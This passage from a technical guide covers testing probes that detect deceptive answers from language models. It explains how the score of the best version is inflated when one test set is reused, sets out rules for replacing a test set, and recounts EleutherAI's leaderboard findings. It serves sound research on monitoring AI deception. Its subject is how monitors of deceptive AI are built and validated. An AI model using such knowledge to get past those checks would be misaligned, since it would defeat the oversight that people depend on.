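Frequent updates are a harder problem because each updated probe is another candidate. Suppose a team tests successive versions on the same 400 deceptive and 3,000 honest answers and keeps the one that scores highest. If the versions are equally good, with true AUROCs of 0.90 and independent errors, the best version's score will be too high by an average of about 0.012 after five versions, 0.020 after 20 and 0.026 after 100. The excess will be smaller if the versions share errors.

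As a proposed rule, a team should replace the test set when any of these happens:

- Someone uses its results to change the features, weights, pooling or threshold, and the next version needs an unbiased score.
- The possible excess from repeated testing is as large as the smallest difference that would change a decision.
- Test examples, or close paraphrases of them, enter the training data.
- The traffic changes so much that the old examples no longer represent it.

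After an update to the language model, the team can reuse the old examples by running the texts through the new model and recording new activations, as long as the labels still hold. A label that depends on what the old model represented as true needs checking again.

A team that expects many updates can collect several test sets at the start and open one for each major release. Between releases, it can compare versions on the selection set or query a reusable holdout. EleutherAI took part in the competition, where teams could submit to a public leaderboard every 30 minutes. It found that detectors near the top whose scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on a new kind of deception. The group therefore stopped relying on small leaderboard gains and assembled a broader test set of 6,168 examples from 28 sources.
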